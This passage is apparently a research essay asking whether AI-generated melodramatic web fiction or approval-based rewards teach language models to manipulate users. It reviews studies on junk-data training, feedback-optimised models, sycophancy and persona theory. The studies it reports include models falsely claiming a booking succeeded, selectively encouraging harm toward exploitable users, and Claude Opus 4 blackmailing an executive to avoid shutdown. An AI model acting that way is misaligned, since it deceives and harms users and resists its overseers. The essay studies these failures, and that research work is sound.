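*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people by distorting, withholding or arranging information so that they decide with a poorer understanding of their situation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures it by having a language model check each answer for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning other people, attempts to make users doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. The researchers report how many answers contain at least one cue and how many contain each.

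That list omits flattery, which researchers usually study as part of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Flattery fits the broader definition when it misleads the user about something they need to know, such as whether a business plan makes sense.

Farm text is full of these techniques. The caption "No one ever blessed me" appeals to guilt, and a story that stops before the reversal withholds information. But a model that writes such a caption on request is only doing what the user asked, as a novelist can write a convincing swindler without swindling anyone. A test of manipulation has to examine how the model treats users who want something else. For example, when a user asks how to cancel a subscription, a manipulative model might tell them how much the staff will miss them.

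Clickbait phrasing is a milder habit. The forum post *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere* collects sentences that only announce the next one, such as "But here's the most unsettling part of all this". The examples come from videos that the post's author believes, but cannot prove, were scripted with a language model's help. Such a sentence delays the information by a few seconds. A teaser at the end of an answer is closer to manipulation, because the user has to ask again to get the rest. This does little harm if the missing part is another pasta recipe, but could do a lot if it is a drug interaction.

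### Training models on Twitter posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on junk posts damages a model in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They started with four models already trained as assistants: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and three Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion. The posts were drawn from a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023, and the researchers defined junk in two ways.

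One definition of junk used popularity and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions.

The other definition used content and style. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high quality, with instructions to treat conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait headlines, spam and boastful lifestyle posts as junk. The high-quality posts served as controls. Three researchers labelled a sample, and their labels matched GPT-4o-mini's 76% of the time.

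Each set of posts had about 1.22 million tokens, roughly as much text as ten novels. Xing and colleagues trained each model on its set three times, using the same next-token training as in pretraining. They then trained the models on 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers, so that the models would respond properly to questions again. They also tried mixtures with 20%, 50% and 80% junk.

The best-known result comes from a multiple-choice test of school science, in which the models had to reason step by step. Llama scored 77.2% without training on any posts, 72.1% after training on the control posts, and 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones. An earlier version of the paper, submitted to a conference as *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, reported a control score of 74.9%, because its control posts could have up to 500 reactions.

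Much of this drop may simply be because a model trained on thousands of very short texts learns to answer briefly, and so does worse on questions that need several steps. After training on short, popular posts, Llama got 501 questions wrong, and in about three quarters of those cases it gave no reasoning at all. Length is not the whole explanation, however. When Xing and colleagues selected junk by length alone, Llama failed 402 questions and skipped its reasoning in only 30% of them.

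### Clickbait posts did less damage

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when it was trained on junk posts instead of the matching control posts. The long-context test measures how well a model finds and combines facts scattered through a long text.

| Model | Reasoning, short and popular posts | Reasoning, clickbait posts | Long context, short and popular posts | Long context, clickbait posts |
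|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 8.9 | 18.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.7 | 0.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Clickbait posts did less damage than short, popular ones in all eight comparisons. Their effect on Llama's reasoning score also disappeared when high-quality posts made up a fifth of the mixture. The score returned to 77.6%, slightly above its level with no clickbait. When control posts made up a fifth of the mixture with short, popular posts, the score was only 64.1%.

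The clickbait definition is more relevant to farm fiction because it describes what a text says and how it tries to attract attention. In the other comparison, a 500-word farm story would belong with the control posts based on its length. It might not count as popular either, since many pages in a crawl have few readers.

The short, popular posts, though, are more like farm stories in some ways. They used "I", "me" and "my" about four times as often as their control posts, and a classifier scored them three times as high for negative sentiment. The clickbait posts were on average slightly less negative than their controls, which included long political commentaries. Neither set is therefore a good substitute for angry first-person stories that are hundreds of words long.

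Some of the damage from clickbait posts may have come from their being short, which also complicates the comparison. In the conference version, the quality label had a correlation of 0.46 with a post's length and only 0.07 with its popularity.

Xing and colleagues tested the two parts of the popularity definition separately on Llama. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, while selecting by length alone lowered it by 10. Popularity therefore seems to mark something besides brevity that harms reasoning, although nobody knows what it is. Selecting by length had the larger effect on safety. It added 28.6 points to a risk score from 0 to 100 for compliance with harmful requests, while selecting by popularity added only 6.4.

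The risk scores also didn't rise steadily with the amount of junk. As the share of short, popular posts increased from none to all, Llama's score went from 68.0 to 68.6, 89.0, 90.6 and then 88.8. Its score before training on any posts was 61.4. In the clickbait comparison, it rose to 83.8 with only high-quality posts and 84.4 with only clickbait, so the high-quality posts weakened its safety training almost as much as clickbait did. Earlier research had found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

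### The personality scores

Xing and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire about what the model would do in different situations. The table gives scores out of 100 for the four traits most relevant to manipulation. Each cell lists the score after the control posts, then the score after the junk posts.

| Model and type of junk | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Agreeableness |
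|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, short and popular | 23.7 → 33.0 | 39.7 → 75.7 | 21.9 → 47.0 | 75.3 → 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, clickbait | 28.5 → 26.1 | 25.8 → 46.1 | 24.2 → 20.9 | 70.6 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, short and popular | 24.1 → 21.8 | 0.3 → 1.1 | 14.2 → 13.3 | 84.7 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, clickbait | 24.2 → 22.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 14.2 → 13.1 | 84.3 → 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, short and popular | 27.5 → 25.2 | 4.4 → 12.2 | 19.9 → 30.0 | 75.1 → 72.8 |
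| Qwen2.5 0.5B, clickbait | 29.7 → 28.7 | 8.0 → 8.1 | 22.5 → 21.5 | 75.9 → 81.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, short and popular | 18.0 → 26.1 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 12.0 → 19.9 | 81.8 → 79.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, clickbait | 15.9 → 18.6 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 8.7 → 12.1 | 80.9 → 83.8 |

Machiavellianism, a readiness to use other people for one's own ends, is the closest of these traits to manipulation. Short, popular posts raised it by 8 or 9 points in two models and lowered it slightly in the other two. Clickbait posts lowered it slightly in three models, raised it by 2.7 points in the fourth, and made all four more agreeable. If clickbait taught these models to manipulate people, the questionnaire did not detect it.

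The other four traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism) changed by less than seven points in 28 of 32 comparisons, with no consistent direction. The largest change was in Llama's openness, which was 16.7 points higher after clickbait than after the control posts.

The highest psychopathy score, 75.7, was Llama's alone. Llama scored 2.2 before training on any posts, 39.7 after training on long posts that nobody had liked, and 75.7 after training on short, popular ones, so about half the increase occurred even with the long posts. In the clickbait mixtures, it scored 25.8, 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1 as the share of junk increased. This erratic pattern suggests that the score depends heavily on details of the training unrelated to junk.

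Qwen3 shows the same problem in reverse. Its Machiavellianism score was 48.0 before the experiment, 18.0 after the control posts and 26.1 after the short, popular ones. Someone who compared only 48.0 and 26.1 would conclude that the short, popular posts had made the model less manipulative.

Xing and colleagues defend the questionnaire by saying that it asks about decisions in specific situations, not for self-descriptions, and that its developers tested it with varied wording. But a model that picks the right option on a questionnaire may still pressure a user in conversation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* reports on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including sales, debate and bargaining. How much a given model manipulated varied with the setting, and the paper concludes that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. A single trait score is therefore unlikely to predict how a model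 will treat its users.

### From a finished model to pretraining

Xing and colleagues trained finished assistants on the posts, then gave them only a short round of instruction training. In pretraining, farm stories would be mixed with a huge amount of other text, and much longer post-training would follow.

Further training can harm a finished model whatever the text. When Llama was trained on ordinary web text instead of the same amount of tweets, its reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 66.6%, a drop more than half as large as the 20-point one after short, popular tweets. Randomly chosen tweets had almost the same effect on reasoning as web text. The long-context test gives better evidence that short, popular tweets do harm of their own, because Llama scored 90.3 after web text, 76.4 after random tweets and 71.0 after short, popular ones.

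The experiment also used very high shares of popular posts. With 20% short, popular posts, Llama's results were almost the same as with none: 71.2% against 72.1% for reasoning, and 23.0 against 23.7 for Machiavellianism. Farm fiction probably makes up far less than 20% of any pretraining corpus, since the rough estimate for all AI-written literature was 0.2%. But the 20% share was only about 240,000 tokens, and a large corpus could contain many times that amount of farm fiction. The experiment cannot show whether the share or the absolute amount matters more.

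The damage was hard to repair. After Xing and colleagues trained the affected Llama model on 50,000 instructions with answers, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, its reasoning score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. Extra training on clean web text helped even less. However, the researchers did not try preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and they reported recovery figures for reasoning, long context and safety but not for personality.

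No independent replication appears to have been published. Xing and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which lost about five points on the science questions after training on short, popular posts. However, they compared it only with the original model. They have also softened their conclusions. In the conference version, they called data quality "a causal driver" of the decline, but in the later version they say the social effects of data "could be" one. They now describe the work as a pilot study and limit its findings to Twitter.

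### Rewarding approval

Manipulation can also arise without any manipulative training text. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes how a model may imitate manipulation in web text or novels, but may also learn to mislead people because they approve of misleading answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on user approval affects a model. They began with a finished Llama 3 model that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Another model played the users and gave each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After each round, training made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions.

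In the booking conversations, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor feedback when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In the therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted support for them. When users were unsure about a risky decision, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. The model first produced these tactics by chance among its own varied answers, without being shown examples, and the feedback reinforced them.

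The model could also learn to manipulate only some users. In one version of the therapy-like chats, 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If farm fiction had a similarly selective effect, a test with average users would miss it.

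Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Safety examples barely helped in the therapy-like chats, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped falsely reporting successful bookings but became more likely to talk users out of travelling.

The study's main weakness is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers. They also call the setting with risky decisions unrealistic, and they did not test real people. The study therefore shows that approval can teach a model to manipulate, but not how often real users' approval does so.

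### Rewarding attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience, which is closer to what fiction farms do. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for products, statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The model then trained on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the readers thought of both versions.

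GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist language in a campaign | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
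| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Their abstract highlights a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. After this training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons. Llama's posts also became more appealing but contained less disinformation than before, so a model can attract more attention without making more things up.

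The sales results leave the cause of the misrepresentation uncertain. When Qwen was trained only on winning pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, though its success with readers hardly changed. Further training of any kind might have made it less careful, and El and Zou cannot rule this out because they compared the trained models with untrained ones. They also showed people 925 pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't test whether they were more misleading.

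El and Zou's simpler method also blurs the line between the two explanations. For a brief *a* and a winning message *m*, it minimises the average of

−log *p*(*m* | *a*),

which is the same calculation as in pretraining, applied to text that an audience preferred. Since farm operators also keep what gets clicks, a developer who trains on their pages could reward attention without intending to. The effect would probably be much weaker, because El and Zou's models trained on nothing but their own winning messages, while a farm story is one document among billions and someone else narrates it.

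### GPT-4o and ChatGPT's teasers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

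The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its first explanation, copied to its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

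This episode is the best real-world evidence that rewarding approval can cause such behaviour. The behaviour began with new post-training and ended when OpenAI restored the earlier version, so the original web text is unlikely to be the cause. But the update also changed how the model used memory and included "fresher data", and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

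The origin of ChatGPT's teasers is less clear. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in mid-March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". MediaCat UK, a marketing publication, linked an increase in this "chatbait" to the arrival of GPT-5.4 and speculated that the model came to use these hooks more because people in testing had asked more follow-up questions after them. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment.

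A model could easily have learned these phrases from clickbait pages, but that would not explain why they became more common from one version to the next. A reward used in training may have caused the increase.

### How much to blame the reward

As with story habits, how far a reward spreads manipulation depends partly on how often the model already produced it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) covers a method that generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that a fraction *q* of a model's answers are manipulative and that the reward always favours them. The chance that the method returns a manipulative answer is then

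1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If *q* is 1% and *N* is 64, the chance of returning a manipulative answer is 47%. If better training text had halved *q* to 0.5%, the chance would be 27%. So the reward causes most of the increase, but the training text still makes a large difference. If the reward always penalised manipulation, the method would return a manipulative answer only if all 64 were manipulative, which would practically never happen with either text.

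*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers have blamed human preferences too much for sycophancy. It follows three open models through their training stages, identifies directions in their internal activity that correspond to sycophancy, and measures how strongly different training datasets activate them. For all three models, the four most sycophantic datasets consisted of worked examples, not preference data. Worked examples also made up much more of the training data than preference data did. The paper concludes that pretraining and worked examples may be the main sources of sycophancy.

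However, there is also evidence that preference tuning contributes to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy. The two sets of findings are compatible if a model first learns to flatter from text and worked examples, and preference tuning then increases the flattery.

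Even if pretraining contributes to sycophancy, farm fiction may not be the reason, since fan mail, customer service scripts and polite emails contain plenty of flattery. Farm stories rarely flatter the reader. They rely more on pity, outrage and suspense, so a model would more plausibly learn from them to appeal to guilt or withhold information. Nobody seems to have traced those habits through a model's training stages.

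Tests of current models don't settle the question either. In some settings in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later. Deception in those settings increased mainly when the scenario rewarded manipulation or the user seemed to permit it. Because these incentives were part of the test rather than rewards during training, the result doesn't show where the models learned to manipulate.

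### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effects of text and reward by training four versions of one model. Two would have farm stories in their pretraining data, and two would have other stories instead. One model in each pair would get ordinary post-training, and the other would get the same post-training plus a reward for users' approval or for longer conversations.

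The replacement stories should match the farm stories in length, subject and the share written by AI. In one, for example, the old woman at her son's wedding would tell the reader in the first line that she owns the hotel. Without matching, the experiment would have the same flaw as the Twitter study, where junk and control posts differed in several ways at once.

The researchers would then have each model talk to users who want ordinary help, including some who are lonely or easily persuaded. They would count the eight cues, along with flattery and withheld information. They would need to test requests for viral posts separately, so that skill at writing bait did not count as manipulating the user.

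If farm text causes manipulation by itself, the model that read farm stories should manipulate more even with ordinary post-training. If the reward is the cause, both models with the extra reward should manipulate more, by about the same amount. A third possibility is that farm stories make little difference until a reward favours what they taught. To test for this, let *m* be the share of conversations with manipulation and calculate

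(*m*(farm, extra reward) − *m*(other, extra reward)) − (*m*(farm, ordinary) − *m*(other, ordinary)).

A clearly positive result would mean that the reward amplifies the effect of the stories.

The researchers would need about 2,300 conversations per model to distinguish a manipulation rate of 1% from one of 2% by the usual statistical standards, and these would be cheap to run. Training would cost far more, especially since each version would need several runs to show how much the results vary by chance. A cheaper design would start from an open base model and add the stories in midtraining, at several doses well below the 20% that had almost no effect on Llama.

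## Whether what stories teach survives post-training

Farm stories enter training long before post-training, so they can affect users only if their effects survive it. Researchers have studied how much survives, but with stories and other writing about AI systems rather than farm stories. Some of what models learned from this text persisted in the finished assistants, and how much depended on when in training the text appeared and how closely it matched the test.

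### The persona selection model

The fullest account of why text about characters might affect an assistant is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026). They start from the idea that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many speakers, which they call personas. They don't claim this idea is original, and it also appears in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. In their version, post-training selects one persona, the Assistant, and refines its traits, so a user of the finished product mostly interacts with that character.

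According to the theory, a training example changes the Assistant by indicating what sort of character would give the answer it contains. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it went on to express a desire to harm people, since a programmer who secretly plants security holes may well be malicious. The same answers did not have this effect when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because a well-meaning programmer might also write it on request. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature controlling the malicious behaviour. In ordinary text, the feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something formed in pretraining.

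In a strict version of the theory, post-training works like updating a probability on evidence. Let *A* be a manipulative character and *H* an honest one, and let the post-training examples be requests *xᵢ* with answers *yᵢ*. Then

*p*(*A* | examples) / *p*(*H* | examples) = *p*(*A*) / *p*(*H*) × ∏ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *A*) / *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *H*).

A corpus full of melodrama could raise the first ratio on the right, because it contains many schemers and people with grudges. Suppose that this ratio starts at 1 to 100, and that the honest character is 2% more likely than the manipulative one to give each of 500 training answers. Training then divides the odds of the manipulative character by 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, which leaves them at 1 to 2 million. If more melodrama had doubled the starting odds, they would still fall to 1 to 1 million.

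The result is different for a character who is honest in every situation that post-training covers but manipulates people elsewhere. During post-training, this character gives the same answers as the honest one, so every factor in the product is 1 and the starting odds don't change. Pretraining should therefore have the most influence in situations that post-training left out. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but Anthropic has since explained one of its own failures in much the same way.

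The theory also suggests that models draw most on the AI characters in their training text, because they learn early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal of AI systems in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this. Farm fiction has very few AI characters, so by this reasoning the Assistant is less likely to take after the schemers in these stories than after HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

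It is an open question how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character accounts for. A model might also have goals of its own, or post-training might build a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to present whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters aims to do so. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds that longer post-training might make assistants less like characters from text. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had no sense that the theory became worse at predicting behaviour that year.

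### Four models with different writing about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed in what their training text contained about AI. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model got this text unfiltered. For the second, the researchers used a word list to remove documents that discussed AI or mentioned menacing machines such as HAL 9000, and replaced them with others from the same corpus. The other two got the unfiltered text plus about 1% of added documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

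Language models wrote the added documents in the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. Each described an AI in a particular dilemma, what it did, and why it rejected the alternative. The documents numbered nearly 15 million, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad ones for each dilemma.

The test put the model itself in such dilemmas and offered it two actions. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The test had 2,671 dilemmas that matched the added documents and 1,503 held-out ones that did not. Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with 2.15 million worked examples followed by more than 250,000 preference pairs, and repeated the test. The table shows how often each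 model chose the misaligned action, in per cent.

| Training text | Base model, matching dilemmas | Base model, held-out dilemmas | Finished model, matching dilemmas | Finished model, held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| About 1% bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| About 1% good examples added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

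Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The unfiltered base model chose it 45% of the time and the model with bad examples 51%, so neither showed a clear preference for bad conduct. The bad examples made no difference on the held-out dilemmas. The good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to dilemmas that no document had described.

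Filtering helped the base model too, but the experiment doesn't show how much harm stories had done, because the word list removed factual writing about AI along with the fiction. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each, so their margins of error reflect changes in the wording and order of the questions but not variation between training runs on the same text.

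### After the same post-training

Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. On the matching dilemmas, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples shrank from 36 points to 22, and the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 to 4. The second gap was wider, about 10 points, when the prompt described the models as AI assistants.

Oddly, after post-training, the model given bad examples chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, less often than the unfiltered model, and did better on the held-out dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad conduct early may have made it easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have found with toxic text. However, the model's misalignment score had already dropped early in midtraining, while its share of bad examples was unchanged, and the team could not explain why.

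Bad examples that came late had the opposite effect. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The base models given bad examples chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time, and still did so 45% and 46% of the time after post-training. Each was trained on about 500 million tokens of bad examples, or 0.1% of its training text. The model that ended up at 27% was trained on 11 times as many. Late good examples also worked, and those models chose the misaligned action 24% and 15% of the time after post-training.

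Better general training might achieve as much as the good examples did. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B, a more capable finished model trained without their documents. It chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, close to the 13% for their own best model in the table. The post-training Tice and colleagues used left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mainly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI.

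Farm fiction would be more likely to affect a model's tone and general conduct than its views on designing a successor, so the personality results are more relevant here. Tice and colleagues used TRAIT, the questionnaire from the Twitter study. In the base models, good examples lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy but had little effect on the five ordinary traits, such as agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the negative traits. So text that strongly affected choices in AI dilemmas had little effect on the finished model's broader personality, at least as measured by a questionnaire.

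### Novels about a helpful AI

The added documents mostly resembled short, dense articles. In the Hyperstition project, Aaron Silverbook's team aimed for the same effect with fiction. They released 500 novel-length retellings of public-domain plots, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI assistant that stays supportive and "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Silverbook doubted that the quality of the prose would matter much for this purpose. He reported that people at AI labs had begun fine-tuning models on the books.

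Tice and colleagues seem to have run the only published test. One of their midtraining mixes contained 5,219 works of public-domain fiction with a good AI written into them, about 881 million tokens in total. This mix matches the Silverbook project's description, and they thank Silverbook's team for stories used in some of their experiments. The short documents reduced misaligned choices substantially more than the stories did, with only about 500 million tokens in midtraining. They describe the outcome for the stories as negative.

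A second set had 28,872 stories about a new kind of benevolent being, whose name was a special token. These stories also did worse than the short documents. When told in its prompt that it was this being, the model trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. But Tice and colleagues had also filtered its training text, which may explain some of the improvement.

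They offer several explanations for the weak results. Most of a novel's words go to plot, scenery and other characters. A model of this size may also be unable to apply lessons from everyday fictional scenes to high-stakes decisions. And the short documents had an advantage over the novels because they described much the same situations as the test.

The first explanation applies less to farm fiction, because a 500-word farm story has little scenery and nearly every sentence is about what the narrator suffers or does about it. The other two apply at least as strongly, since a story set at a wedding reception resembles the test even less than one set on a Mississippi raft with an AI on board.

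### The blackmail test

Anthropic got better results from stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, an AI monitoring a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

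Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats, but in the test the model used tools and acted on its own. They hypothesize that a model without relevant training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story would.

One of their results fits this hypothesis. In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. The unfamiliar name may have made the model less likely to act as the character that post-training had shaped. But the model still misbehaved often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehavior.

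A more direct test would keep the dilemma and change how it is told. If dramatic convention causes the blackmail, models should blackmail less often when the same facts appear in a dull maintenance log than in a tense exchange of emails. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to change what a model expected of AI characters, so they generated stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories were plainly fictional and did not focus on blackmail or similar temptations. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories.

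A later set contained about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens), many about ordinary but difficult conversations. The narration described the character's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large, carefully built mix of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though that drop can't be credited to the stories alone.

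Examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct much more when they included reasons. When the team trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test, average misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. Stories may help in the same way, since a narrator can explain why a character acts as it does.

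These stories may also have worked because they were much shorter than the Hyperstition novels and concentrated on the AI's decisions. They averaged about 2,500 tokens, compared with about 169,000 for the works that Tice and colleagues used. Claude is also far more capable than a 6.9-billion-parameter research model, so it may be better at applying a story's lesson elsewhere.

### A hypothesis reported as a finding

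The Next Web presented the explanation as more certain than it was, reporting that Anthropic had traced the blackmail to science fiction and that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". Kutasov and colleagues called the idea a hypothesis and wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from such stories. Their experiments added good stories to a model's training instead of removing the bad ones from its pretraining. Good stories could improve its behaviour even if bad stories had not caused the problem.

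The article also conflated two sets of training data, the transcripts and the stories. It describes fictional AI characters who face the same kinds of dilemma as Claude did in the test and choose differently. The transcripts had such dilemmas, but the stories were not designed around them. The difference matters because improvement after training on unrelated stories is much better evidence of a general change in character than improvement after training on dilemmas like those in the test. Near the end, the article does call the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

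Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered, and think that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough. They also note that their tests cover few scenarios, that most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet and Haiku models, and that other companies' models might respond differently.

### Effects that fade or stay narrow

The benefits of Anthropic's documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but the team used only environments that targeted harmlessness. Post-training therefore encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. Ordinary post-training mostly teaches other things, and could weaken a lesson without contradicting it.

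In a smaller experiment, reported in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. It also showed more compassion towards humans, although the documents were not about them. But its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the first comparison is weak evidence of which format works better. The evidence that the effect was lost is clearer, though the effect might have lasted longer if the documents had been mixed in throughout pretraining.

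A lesson can also last but apply only to situations like those in which the model learned it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from this training. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internal workings to "anticipate how our training will shape model alignment in the future", which suggests that the company cannot yet predict this reliably. If deliberate training in good conduct can have such narrow effects, what a model learns by accident from farm stories may also remain confined to stories.

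### From stories about AI to stories about people

All of these experiments used text related to AI. Lessons from farm stories could still affect an assistant, because a model represents human and artificial characters partly in the same way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that found internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that activated when ordinary text contained human characters with those traits. When the researchers strengthened these features, the assistant showed the same traits.

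A plot might also survive post-training without the character. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate a whole story around the Assistant, and that the story can develop in ways the Assistant never intended. They compare this to the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which a chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. If they are right, a model that has learned many melodramatic plots might continue one whenever its situation resembles the opening.

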